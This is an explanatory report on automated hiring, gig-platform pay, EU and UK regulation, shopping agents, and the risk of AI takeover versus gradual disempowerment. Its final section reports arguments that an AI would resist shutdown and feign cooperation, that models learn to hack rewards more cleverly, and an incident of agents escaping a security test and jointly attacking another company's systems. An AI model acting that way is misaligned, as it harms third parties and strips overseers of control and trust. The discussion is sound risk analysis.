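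One result can affect a person's applications to several employers in two ways. Sometimes the employers use the same model, as happened with 42 of the pymetrics models, though few people applied to two employers that shared one. More often the employers use different models that score the same game results, because pymetrics stores an applicant's results and reuses them for 330 days. Someone who plays badly once therefore has that performance counted in every pymetrics application she makes during that period.

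### Ten employers, one verdict

Suppose a woman applies to ten employers, each of which rejects half of its applicants. If they judge her independently, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.5^10, or 1 in 1,024. If they all rely on the same verdict, the chance is 1 in 2.

| | Ten independent verdicts | One shared verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that all ten reject her | 0.1% | 50% |
| Chance that all ten accept her | 0.1% | 50% |
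| Average number that accept her | 5 | 5 |

Employers that share a verdict each accept as many applicants as they would if they decided separately, but half of the applicants get every acceptance and the other half get none.

The pymetrics records fall between these extremes. Bommasani and colleagues define systemic rejection as the software recommending a person for none of the positions they applied for. This happened to 10% of people who applied for four positions and 4% of those who applied for ten. To estimate the role of chance, the researchers calculated how often a group of randomly chosen applicants, one for each of the same positions, would all have been rejected. The actual rate was higher than this baseline for every number of applications. As a rough guide, if the software rejects the average 41.8% of applicants for each position, chance alone would lead to about 3% of people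 being rejected for all four positions they applied for.

The 4% figure represents only about 21 people, because 522 applicants made exactly ten applications. The result is much more reliable for the roughly 505,000 who made two to four. The 84% of applicants who applied only once provide no evidence on whether verdicts repeat.

The researchers also had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models. None of the 939 people with usable results failed every model, and the least successful passed 52. But nobody applies for every kind of job, so the researchers then limited each person to models that shared applicants with those the person had actually faced. Under that limit, an applicant had to try 25 models to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%. If the models' decisions had been independent, ten would have been enough.

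### Bad luck or bad fit?

Some people may be rejected repeatedly because they would do the work badly, and careful recruiters would tend to reject them too. Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of how good the applicants were, so they can't tell how much of the pattern comes from the software and how much from the applicants.

For comparison, economists in an earlier experiment sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, most of which presumably screened in their own ways. The rate of systemic rejection was close to the chance baseline. However, the economists had designed the applicants to be about equally appealing, so employers had little reason to reject the same ones. Real applicants differ, so they would probably face systemic rejection more often than chance predicts even if employers did not share a vendor.

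The study covers one vendor that tests people with games, and software that reads CVs may behave differently. The researchers also don't know whom the employers finally hired.

The evidence on race depends less on the question of fit, because US regulators can start an investigation without settling that question. They look more closely when one group's pass rate is significantly below four-fifths of the most successful group's. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, which is well within the limit. But in 10.6% of individual positions, the pass rate for Black applicants fell short of it, and those positions received a quarter of Black applicants' applications. Applicants can't avoid these positions because employers don't advertise their pass rates.

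### The case for a shared algorithm

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that a shared algorithm is less harmful than its critics suppose, mainly because employers have a fixed number of jobs to fill. Suppose 1,000 people apply to the ten employers above, and each employer has 40 jobs. Independent screening lets nearly all 1,000 past at least one employer's software, and a shared verdict lets through only 500, but 400 people get jobs either way.

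For the same reason, rejection by one firm need not mean rejection by all. If firms rank applicants with a shared algorithm and hire in turn, the first firm hires the top candidate and the second hires the runner-up.

This is a good answer to the claim that shared algorithms create unemployment, but it offers less to the 500 people whom the shared algorithm rejected before anyone had read their applications. Hedden and Raghavan reply that having a person read an application does little for someone who doesn't get the job, though they accept that an interview can be useful practice. They also doubt that the same people would lose out year after year, because any decent algorithm would take account of new qualifications and recent work.

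A related objection concerns agency, people's power to improve their prospects by their own effort. A person who fails one employer's test can usually prepare better for the next, but not if the second employer simply receives the first one's score. Hedden and Raghavan call this a caricature, since a better shared algorithm would respond to things applicants can change. They add that the freedom to send out many applications tends to favour people with time and money. Yet pymetrics came fairly close to the caricature, because for 330 days an applicant could learn from her rejections, or finish a degree, without changing the game results on file.

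They also consider the opposite worry, that using a single test lets everyone cram for the same thing. They propose combining many algorithms into one, for example by averaging their scores, so that an applicant gains little from a trick that works on one of them.

Combining algorithms also answers the objection that several judges know more than one. In a simulation with 1,000 candidates, Hedden and Raghavan gave each firm a slightly wrong estimate of every candidate's ability. Firms that used their own estimates hired better people than firms that shared a single set of equally accurate estimates. Firms that all used the average of everyone's estimates did best. With ten firms, averaging cuts the typical error from 0.5 to about 0.16 on the simulation's scale, because independent mistakes partly cancel out. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that real algorithms often make the same mistakes,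 which would shrink the gain.

They are more persuaded by the objection that employers who all follow one ranking may never try out an unusual candidate, and so never learn that the ranking was wrong. In their simulations, separate algorithms were better than a single shared ranking at finding out who was good. A combined algorithm did this equally well and hired better people along the way.

A combined algorithm could be impractical to build. If it pools hiring managers' judgments, somebody has to ask every manager about every applicant, which is the work the software was supposed to save. A combined algorithm would also make its remaining mistakes harder to escape, because no employer would judge applicants differently. And the argument assumes that firms work down a ranked list until they have filled their posts, whereas pymetrics usually applied a cut-off. An employer that readvertises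 a job instead of lowering the cut-off may leave it empty for months.

Hedden and Raghavan ask whether one shared algorithm is worse than several, but that question matters less to an applicant who doesn't want software to judge her at all. She probably can't refuse the screening games and still be considered. Her best chance is an employer with few enough applications to read them all, or a friend inside the firm.

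### Uber's variable pay

Software plays a larger role in gig work, where people take jobs one at a time through an app. It offers workers each job, sets the pay and can contribute to decisions to close their accounts.

Uber used to base fares in Britain on time and distance and keep a fixed share, at first 20% and later 25%. It introduced dynamic pricing in London in early 2023 and in the rest of the country by that summer. The passenger's fare and the driver's pay now vary separately from trip to trip, and the driver doesn't see the fare.

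Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, compared pay before and after the change. They worked with a group that helps gig workers obtain their data, and 258 drivers gave them records of 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Average hourly pay, after inflation but before fuel and other costs, depends on which hours count:

| | Year before | Year after | Change |
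|---|---|---|---|
| Per hour on trips and driving to pick-ups | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |
| Per hour logged in and available | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |

The two rows imply that drivers spent about 60% of their logged-in time on paid work before the change and 53% after. If so, roughly four-fifths of the fall in the second row came from longer waits. Uber doesn't pay for waiting, so extra drivers cost it very little.

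The researchers also followed the 114 drivers who had worked throughout both years. Their average earnings fell from £18.52 to £17.07 an hour, and 93 of them earned less than before. The paper's figures show a smaller drop for this group than for all drivers, although its text describes the drop as larger.

Uber says that its average cut has stayed stable, and the study found that drivers' share of the fare, averaged across trips, was still 75%. But this average counts every trip equally, so it hides the bigger cut Uber took of expensive trips. A driver who gets £9 of a £10 fare and £24 of a £40 fare has an average share of 75% but receives only 66% of the money. Binns and colleagues found that the amount Uber kept per hour of driving, before its other costs, rose by 38%.

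The study can't show that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay, because passenger demand and the number of drivers changed over the same period. The 114 volunteers may have been unhappier with Uber than most drivers, but they don't include anyone who quit, and those people may have lost more. Drivers' knowledge of which trips paid well also stopped being useful in 2023. A model trained on that year's trips predicted the pay for 2024 trips well, so drivers may be able to learn the new pattern.

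American figures look better for drivers. *Inside the Q2 2026 rideshare economy* (2026), from the industry data firm Gridwise, puts average gross pay at a record $15.78 a trip that quarter. Platform fees per trip grew faster than fares, by 14% at Uber and 26% at Lyft. Pay per trip doesn't count the time between trips, where the British drivers lost most.

### Using several apps

Ride-hailing drivers can protect themselves by working for more than one app. In February 2024, Lyft promised drivers in some American cities at least 70% of what passengers paid each week, after outside fees, and began showing them how it divided each fare. It extended these terms to the whole country three months later. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (Li, Liu and Sundararajan, 2026) studies the effects of the change by comparing Los Angeles with two neighbouring markets that got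 the terms only in the national rollout.

Drivers covered by the new terms spent 8.6% to 33.3% more hours a week on Lyft, depending on the method, and earned more per hour. Preliminary results suggest that drivers who also used other apps responded more strongly, probably because they moved hours from a competitor. An app that wants those drivers has a reason to pay them better. Lyft supplied the data but did not fund the study.

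Apps can also make it expensive for drivers to split their week between them. Suppose one app offers a £60 bonus for 50 trips in a week. A driver who does 30 trips there and 20 for a rival gets no bonus, so the rival has to pay him £3 more per trip to make up for it. *Exclusionary effects of incentive schemes* (2026) argues that competition authorities have lacked a clear way to tell bonuses that reward hard work from those that mainly keep drivers away from rivals.

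Some drivers don't see a real choice. In *The human price of dynamic pay*, a report for the Trades Union Congress, Britain's union federation, Sharp interviewed 11 workers. One, a London driver for nearly nine years, had watched other platforms come and go and concluded, "If I am doing this job, I will be working with Uber." The federation campaigns against variable pay and chose its cases, so the interviews show what dependence is like but not how common it is.

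Many gig workers have another income. In Estonia, about 70% of platform workers also have a salaried job, a researcher told ERR News in *How will the incoming platform work law affect workers' security?* (2026). But about a quarter of the 55,000 Estonians who do platform work each week put in at least 50 hours. According to Lyft's *2025 Economic Impact Report* (2026), 77% of its Philadelphia drivers have or are seeking a job outside app work, a figure that doesn't separate people who have an alternative from those still looking for one.

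A job can be hard to leave even when it pays badly. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) describes a survey of more than 1,000 food couriers in Paris and Bordeaux, who worked an average of 63 hours a week for less than €4 an hour after expenses. People who stay on those terms presumably expect even less elsewhere, so in the exit-cost formula their value outside is lower than their already low value inside.

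### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union has tried to improve conditions for workers who remain subject to these systems. Its 2024 Platform Work Directive covers work that a business organises through a website or app using automated monitoring or decisions. It applies to platforms for taxi drivers, couriers, cleaners and translators, but not to the ordinary employers that bought pymetrics's software.

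The directive requires platforms to tell workers about the automated systems that monitor them and make decisions about them. Workers can ask for a human to review significant decisions and can contest those that affect their working conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*. These rights go further than Europe's general rules on automated decisions. Human Rights Watch says the directive also bans firing by algorithm. Platforms may not track off-duty workers, monitor their private conversations or predict whether they will join a union. They must also consult workers' representatives before making big changes to the software.

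The directive also presumes that a worker is an employee if the facts show that the platform directs and controls the work. Control by software counts as evidence, according to The Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). The platform then has to prove that the worker is not an employee. Employees can claim a minimum wage and sick pay, which would matter most to full-time drivers. Some part-timers may not want the change. In Lyft's Philadelphia figures, half of drivers would stop driving if they had to become traditional employees, although Lyft has an interest in that result.

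None of these rules bans variable pay or gives a driver the right to work without the algorithm. They strengthen voice more than exit.

Most workers don't have the new rights yet. Only four of the 27 member states, Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, met the 2 December 2026 deadline, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026), an Italian summary of EUobserver reporting. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employee status. Human Rights Watch found that eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft law as of late November. The European Commission can take late governments to court, and in 2025 judges fined Germany €34 million for being late to implement a different directive. Some governments may be waiting because they hope the EU will weaken the rules, as employers' groups have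 asked.

### Workers, sellers and savers

Workers find it harder than savers to avoid automated systems, because they have only their own time to sell and usually need to sell most of it to pay the rent. High-speed trading, by contrast, costs a saver only a few pounds a year, even if she does nothing to avoid it.

Whether workers can leave a platform more easily than sellers depends on the worker. A full-time Uber driver, like a seller who relies on Amazon for customers, can't take his passengers with him to another app. Switching is easier for him than for a seller who uses Amazon's warehouses, because he can use the same car for any app. He stays because he would earn less elsewhere, and the difference is largest where one app has most of the passengers. A driver who also has a salaried job can leave more easily than most sellers who live off a marketplace.

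Job applicants have the least control over the software, because they don't choose it and often don't know which vendor supplies it. A seller can at least see that her product has lost the Buy Box and ask why. But an applicant needs only one employer to say yes, and the pymetrics simulation suggests that nearly everyone who applies widely enough will get past some employer's software. People whose savings won't last through months of applications are the most likely to be shut out.

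## Do legal rights and personal AI agents make it easier to leave?

Legal rights make some systems easier to leave, mostly by reducing the effort of cancelling a subscription or changing a default. Personal AI agents may help more, because a shopper who has an agent buy her kettle no longer has to go through the ranked results herself. Neither helps people much if they face an automated system only because somebody else uses it, such as a tenant whose landlord sets rents with software.

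### Refusing an automated decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right to refuse a decision that software makes alone if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples are an automatic refusal of online credit and recruitment without human involvement.

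A firm may still automate the decision if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can contest the decision and ask for a human to review it, but this doesn't give them a way to apply without the software.

The right also doesn't apply if an employee really weighs the software's output before deciding, and courts have examined whether that happens. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber had dismissed drivers by automated decision, because human involvement was little more than symbolic. Later that year the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. The same reasoning might apply to a hiring vendor whose scores employers rarely overrule. These cases show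 that the right can work for people with lawyers, but not how many others use it.

California's rules on automated decision-making took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses that already use the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply, so there is no evidence yet of people using the right to opt out. The rules cover larger businesses that handle Californians' data, and apply to decisions about lending, housing, education, work and healthcare in which software replaces or largely replaces human judgment. People can opt out unless the business lets them appeal to a person who can overturn the result. Employers have a further exception for hiring, assigning work and setting pay if the software works as intended and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. Job applicants may therefore gain no right to refuse screening software.

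Both laws concern decisions about a particular person. They probably do not cover a program that sets the same rent for a flat whoever applies, or one that ranks a company's kettles. The Platform Work Directive and laws on personalised pricing cover some cases that these two laws do not.

### Moving to a rival

Since March 2024 the EU's Digital Markets Act has required gatekeepers to make it easier for their European users to switch to competitors. Those that control an operating system must show a choice screen where users pick a search engine or browser. Gatekeepers must also let people and businesses take their data with them, and Apple has had to allow other app stores on iPhones.

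Choice screens have moved market shares very little. Google began showing one on European Android phones after an earlier antitrust case, and the economists Decarolis, Li and Paternollo estimated that its share of searches fell by less than one percentage point. Google's share fell much further in Russia, where Yandex was already a strong local rival. The model in the American search experiment also showed a small effect, with Bing gaining only 1.3 points from a choice screen. Small firms can still gain a lot relative to their size. Mozilla reported that daily use of its Firefox browser on iPhones roughly doubled in France and Germany after the new screens appeared, though from a tiny share.

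In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has proposed choice screens for Android phones and the Chrome browser. In September 2026 it widened the proposal to include AI assistants such as ChatGPT. Google objected that popular assistants would crowd out the smaller search engines the screens are meant to help, according to the Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad. The CMA was still considering the replies in October.

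Data portability makes it easier to leave a service when customers stay because of the data it holds on them. The CMA's *Google search data portability conduct requirement* (2026), in force since June, obliges Google to provide free tools that transfer a consumer's search history to another company with her authorisation. In the EU, Amazon sellers have a right to the data their shops generate, but rival marketplaces don't have to display the sellers' old reviews.

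Rival app stores have struggled. Setapp Mobile, one of the first on European iPhones, announced in early 2026 that it would close, citing Apple's complicated terms. In 2025, the European Commission had fined Apple €500 million for stopping developers from telling customers about cheaper offers outside its store. In July 2026, the Commission ordered Google to share search data with competitors and open Android to other companies' AI (Euronews, *EU orders Google to open Android to rival AI services*, 2026). A better rival search engine would help people who want to leave Google more than another screen asking whether they want to switch.

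The Act also bars gatekeepers from preventing sellers from charging less on other sites. The FTC accuses Amazon of this kind of conduct in America.

### Cancelling Amazon Prime

Prime is Amazon's paid membership, which includes free delivery. The FTC sued Amazon in 2023, alleging that it had enrolled people without their clear consent and then made leaving difficult. To cancel online, a member had to go through a process with four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. Amazon staff called it "Iliad", after Homer's long poem. Business Insider reported that cancellations fell by 14% at one point in 2017, after Amazon introduced the process.

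Amazon settled in September 2025 without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, to show a clear button for declining Prime, and to make cancelling as simple as joining. The settlement binds only Amazon. The 2010 law behind the case also covers other online subscriptions that renew automatically, but an appeals court struck down the FTC's stricter "click to cancel" rule in July 2025.

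A Prime member has already paid for delivery, so buying a kettle from Amazon looks cheaper than buying it from a shop that charges for postage. After she cancels, other shops compete on more equal terms, although Amazon still ranks whatever she sees when she goes back.

### Search without the AI answers

Many publishers want Google to list their articles but not to use them to write answers. Google's AI Overviews are summaries that appear above the ordinary links, and its AI Mode answers questions in a conversation. For both, Google's software finds relevant pages and bases its text on them, a step called grounding. *Google Must Let Websites Opt Out Of AI Search Features In UK* (Southern, 2026) describes the old trade-off, in which a publisher that kept its text out of AI Overviews also lost the excerpts under its normal links. Axel Springer had accepted similarly bare links in 2014 and gave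 up after two weeks.

The CMA ended this trade-off on 3 June 2026 with its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), which obliges Google to let publishers withhold their content, down to a single page, from grounding and from the training of its AI models. Google must not penalise them for this in ordinary search results. But Google doesn't have to remove what its models have already learned, and it can still use withheld articles that appear in open-source datasets.

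Publishers also asked for a separate switch for each AI feature. A summary that answers a simple query may replace a visit to the publisher's site, while the same article could attract readers in a longer AI Mode conversation. The CMA refused because it thought more switches would complicate the choice and had seen no evidence that publishers needed them.

Google opened its opt-out to websites worldwide on 31 August, but page-level control isn't due until March 2027. Few publishers seem to have used the opt-out. Chris Dicker, who runs the publisher Candr Media, said that "everyone is holding off" until Google revealed how many clicks its AI features send, according to Digiday's *As publishers await click data, Google’s AI visibility push complicates the opt-out*.

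Google released those figures around the CMA's deadline of 3 December. One entertainment publisher was pleasantly surprised by a click rate above 1%, Digiday's *Media Briefing* reported, but the data don't show which queries the clicks came from. Click data may not decide whether publishers opt out. Some now sell brands their influence over what AI answers contain, a business that depends on staying in those answers, according to Digiday's *Google expands AI search click data to publishers globally*.

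Suppose 100 people a day would click a publisher's link if Google showed no AI answer. Thubron's *Google ordered to let publishers in UK opt out of AI search* cites a 2025 Pew Research Center finding that people were almost 50% less likely to click links when an AI Overview appeared. At that rate, the AI answer leaves the publisher with about 50 visits, plus perhaps 5 from being one of its sources. If the publisher opts out, it loses those 5 and doesn't regain the missing 50, because Google can still write the answer from rivals' articles.

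The publisher therefore loses few visits by opting out, and most of its loss comes from indirect exposure. If every publisher with the story opted out, Google might have nothing to write from, and each could return to 100 visits. But if even one stayed in, Google could still write the answer, and each of the others would get 5 more visits by opting back in. The Pew figure may exaggerate the loss, because AI answers probably appear more often on simple questions, where fewer people would have clicked through anyway.

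Some publishers told the CMA that they would feel unable to opt out in practice, and asked for rules on payment. The CMA replied that it would watch how the requirement affects what publishers are paid and could bring forward further measures.

The European Commission opened an investigation in December 2025 into Google's use of publishers' content for AI, and had not reached a decision by early December 2026. In summer 2026 it asked publishers whether they would use the opt-out and why, according to CNA's *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out*. Five French trade bodies complained to the Commission in October, after Google launched its AI answers in France in July. Their members measured widespread falls in traffic, though the size of the falls varied a good deal between sites, according to Journal du Net's *Les éditeurs en ligne portent plainte contre Google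 auprès de la Commission*.

In July 2026, the European Commission found that Google ranked its own services, such as flight and hotel search, too favourably (*Case DMA.100193*). The decision does not cover AI Overviews (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*).

Copyright may give European publishers more control over how AI services use their articles. On 3 November, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, gave his opinion in a publisher's case against Google. *AI Cannot Build Its News Services at Journalism’s Expense* (2026), a statement by the European Publishers Council, welcomed his view that a chatbot may need a publisher's permission even if it rewords an article. He also thought that AI services must respect paywalls and blocks on bots. The opinion doesn't bind the court, and it leaves facts unprotected,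 so a chatbot could still draw on a rival's report of the same event.

Turkey's competition board has moved faster than the Commission. It opened an investigation and, as an interim measure, ordered Google to let news publishers make choices about AI without affecting their place in its other services, according to TRT Haber's *Rekabet Kurulu'ndan Google'ın yapay zeka hizmetlerine soruşturma*.

### Sending an agent to the shop

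A shopping agent is an AI program that looks for a product and can buy it for its user. It can read fifty kettle listings in the time a person reads five. Places near the top of the results are valuable because searching takes effort, and an agent reduces that effort. Marketplaces earn money from those places. The Daily Upside's *The Bots Are Ready to Shop But Are the Humans?* puts Amazon's expected advertising sales for 2026 at nearly $84 billion, much of it from merchants who pay to appear higher in the results.

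The AI company Perplexity offers such an agent, the Assistant, in its Comet browser. When a shopper asks for a kettle, Comet loads Amazon's pages on her own computer, as any browser would. The Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions on where to go next. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*).

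Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, America's main anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law. It alleged that Comet posed as an ordinary Chrome browser and put customers' data at risk. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney barred Comet from customers' accounts while the case continued. She found strong evidence that it had entered them "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", according to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Wins Preliminary Injunction Against Perplexity’s Comet*. On that view, a shopper can't authorize an agent to use her account just by giving it her password, because the platform must also agree.

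The Ninth Circuit overturned the order on 4 August. It treated the Assistant as a tool and held that the person using it accesses Amazon's computers. Because Perplexity only receives screenshots and sends instructions, the court found that Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claim. Blocking the company, the court wrote, "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". On 10 September it rejected another request from Amazon, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

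Eslinger (2026) reported in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* on 1 December that a federal judge had cut parts of Amazon's amended complaint but let its claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead. The August ruling depended on how Comet works on a shopper's own computer, so an agent that browsed from its maker's servers might fare worse in court.

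Amazon also uses its agreement with shoppers to keep agents out. On 20 September it blocked Muse, Meta's shopping agent, and told shoppers that using it broke that agreement. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026) points out that the agreement binds the customer, while Amazon's complaints are all about Meta. Amazon objected that Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to store customers' login details. The security worry is reasonable, since a rival browser maker had found a flaw in Comet that let attackers read a user's other open tabs.

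So an American shopper can probably use an agent like Comet on Amazon without exposing its maker to a hacking claim, but she may be breaking Amazon's terms. Walmart, Best Buy and Shopify, which runs online shops for many small sellers, welcome outside agents, so she can use one more easily there. eBay and the department store Kohl's restrict them to varying degrees. Amazon also offers its own agent, Alexa for Shopping, but a shopper who uses it still relies on Amazon to choose what she sees.

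### The agent as a new ranking system

An agent that ignores Amazon's product ranking has to rank the products itself. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock shopping site where AI models chose products, and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. All the models favoured the top row, though they preferred different columns. They were less likely to choose products marked as sponsored and more likely to choose those the site endorsed. A seller could gain a good deal of business by having another AI rewrite a product description to suit the models doing the shopping.

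These agents therefore escaped the platform's advertisements but not its ranking, and they gave sellers a new system to manipulate. The experiment used 2025 models, and newer ones may shop better.

If many buyers use similar agents, they may also all choose the same thing. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, simulated this in road freight. Each day for thirty days, fifty AI agents acting for companies shipping goods each ranked their top three of twenty hauliers. If the first was full, the load went to the second, or to the third if the second was full too. Hauliers raised their prices when busy and earned ratings for completed jobs.

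On the first day, the three most popular hauliers received an average of 79% of the agents' first choices, compared with about 18% if the agents had chosen at random. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google picked the same favourite when given the same twenty hauliers. The favourite couldn't carry everything, so some loads went to others, including newcomers with no ratings. By the end of the month, the top three's share had settled at about 42%.

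That partial recovery was expensive. The average price rose from 0.53 to 0.96 on the simulation's scale, and the shippers' gains from trade halved.

Ezaki and colleagues then tried several remedies. Dividing the shippers among the three companies' models made no clear difference, so a shipper who switched to another company's agent to avoid the crowd might well have faced the same crowding. Showing how much room each haulier had left worked much better. It doubled the shippers' gains and cut the top three hauliers' share to 29%, compared with 46% in comparable runs without it. Shorter lists also helped, as agents spread their choices fairly well when they saw ten hauliers or fewer. The Claude agents did so by the end of the month even with all twenty on the list.

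The first-day figure is probably a worst case, because all fifty agents had the same instructions apart from their stated priorities. But the simulated hauliers never tried to influence the agents' choices, as real sellers would. Bookings also spread across more hauliers mainly because lorries fill up. A kettle maker can usually produce more kettles, so shoppers' agents wouldn't have to settle for their second choice, and one popular kettle might keep most of the sales.

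Agents could also become hard to leave. An agent that has learned a shopper's sizes, tastes and payment details has some of the data that made online services hard to switch from. Its maker may also have interests other than the shopper's. Meta, for example, says that how people use Muse can influence the ads it shows them.

### Which exit costs fall

The tools act on different parts of the exit-cost formula:

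| Tool | Effect on exit cost | Effect on indirect exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Easy cancellation | Lowers the switching cost | None |
| Choice screens | Lower a switching cost that was already small | None |
| Data portability | Lowers the switching cost where data are the obstacle | None |
| Human review of a decision | Little, because the person stays in the system | None |
| Freedom to charge less on other sites | Raises the value outside for sellers | Lowers it for shoppers at other shops |
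| Publishers' AI opt-out | Keeps their ordinary search listing | None while rivals stay in |
| Shopping agents | Raise the value outside for shoppers | May add to it, if many agents choose alike |

Only sellers' freedom to charge less on other sites clearly reduces indirect exposure, because it limits what the platform may do to everyone and doesn't depend on each person leaving. New Jersey's ban on coordinated rents would work the same way. Without such a rule, an AI agent can speed up a tenant's search, but in a suburb like Irvine it would still find few large buildings that set their rents by hand.

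## How does this differ from the fear of a single controlling AI?

The best-known fear about AI is that one system, or a group of systems working together, takes control of the world and people can't take it back. The dependence on automated systems in trading, rents and online shops has no such controller. Landlords, funds and shops each chose software for their own reasons, and tenants and savers live with the combined result. Some researchers think much more capable AI could deepen this kind of dependence until people lost control of society, even if no AI tried to take it.

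### Takeover

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world in which one decision-maker has the highest authority and can defeat any challenge to it. That decision-maker could be a dictator, a democratic world government or, as Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014), an AI. A project that got far enough ahead of its rivals might build a system so capable that nobody could catch up with it or stop it. Whatever its goal, such an AI would have a reason to gather resources and keep people from switching it off, since both would help it reach that goal. If people didn't share the goal, the AI might cooperate only while they could still correct it.

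Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave a recent version of this argument in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. On 9 November 2026 he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (reproduced in Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). By takeover he means that AI systems pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as one person trying to stop the US military.

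Christiano put the chance at roughly even if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hopes it is much lower, because he doesn't expect them to go that fast. He has no model behind these figures and calls any number a subjective opinion. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026).

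He traces the danger to training. Developers reward AI models for high scores, which a model can sometimes get by cheating. When developers penalise cheating, some models learn to cheat more cleverly. A system that came to treat people as an obstacle to its score would have a reason to overpower them.

The controlling AI in this argument could be many programs acting together. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of a security test and attacked systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack and divided up the work, according to Fakti's *Paul Christiano* (2026). Wiblin describes the episode as much like a takeover attempt, except that the agents didn't see people as obstacles or aim to take over. Thousands of copies of an AI could act as one controller if they shared an aim and worked together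 against anyone who interfered.

### Losing control without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a way for people to lose control in which no AI has to plot against them. Their argument makes six claims:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people's interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems in line partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems need human work and thought.
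3. If AI replaces that work, people will have less influence over the systems, which may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards behaviour that harms people, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another. Companies that no longer need workers, for example, can spend their wealth on changing the law.
6. If all the systems drift together, people could become unable to command resources or influence events, and in the worst case unable to survive.

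Much of the argument depends on the second claim. A strike hurts a factory because it can't run without its workers. A government that taxes wages needs people to have jobs, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Nobody designed these checks as a safety system. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that people underrate them because no society has ever been without them.

Competition drives the process. A firm that lets AI make its decisions may work faster and more cheaply than one that waits for a manager, so firms that hold out lose business. Kulveit and colleagues add that a company can copy an AI in moments, while a new worker needs years of education. Employers must also pay payroll taxes and provide safe conditions for human workers, but not for programs. People who expect AI to take over a kind of work may stop training for it, which makes human workers even less competitive.

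People could grow richer for a long time while losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live well but have less and less say, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to get food and housing.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call a similar process "erosion of control" and explain in more detail why it would be hard to undo. AI first writes emails, then runs projects, and eventually manages supply chains that no person can follow. Meanwhile, people lose the skills they would need to take over again. Switching the AI off would then be like switching off the power grid, which a government could do, but only with immense disruption. A country that removed AI from its armed forces would also fall behind rivals that kept it. Hendrycks and colleagues regard this as one of several ways to lose control.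 Others include a person deliberately releasing a dangerous AI, and automated AI research moving faster than its safeguards.

*What Failure Looks Like*, Christiano's 2019 essay, described a failure with no malicious actor years before the Hinton Lectures. In it, AI becomes very good at pursuing measurable goals, so it might reduce the number of reported crimes without making anyone safer, and society slowly loses the ability to tell the difference. The essay also describes AI systems that seek influence. The first failure could make the second easier, because if AI already ran most institutions, a group of systems that stopped cooperating would have little left to take over.

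In 2023, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell imagined a "production web" in which companies buy management software, and those that hand over the most decisions to it grow fastest. The automated companies come to trade mainly with one another. Their boards can't follow what the companies are doing, but find it hard to object while profits are high. Eventually the companies use up resources people need to live, such as farmland and drinking water, though no company set out to do so.

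### The two fears compared

| | Takeover | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | An AI, or many AIs working together | Many firms, governments and individuals, each for itself |
| Does it need intent? | Yes, at least an AI that pursues a goal against people's wishes | No |
| Warning signs | AI that deceives its testers, evades monitoring or gains access nobody gave it | People overrule AI less often, lose skills, and earn a smaller share of income |
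| Is there something to switch off? | Yes, if people notice in time and can reach every copy | Any one system, but not all of them without great cost |
| What if every AI did what its owner wanted? | Most of the danger would go | Most of the danger could remain |
| Can people reverse it? | Probably not after it succeeds | Yes at first, but at a rising cost |

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) makes a similar distinction, classifying gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents.

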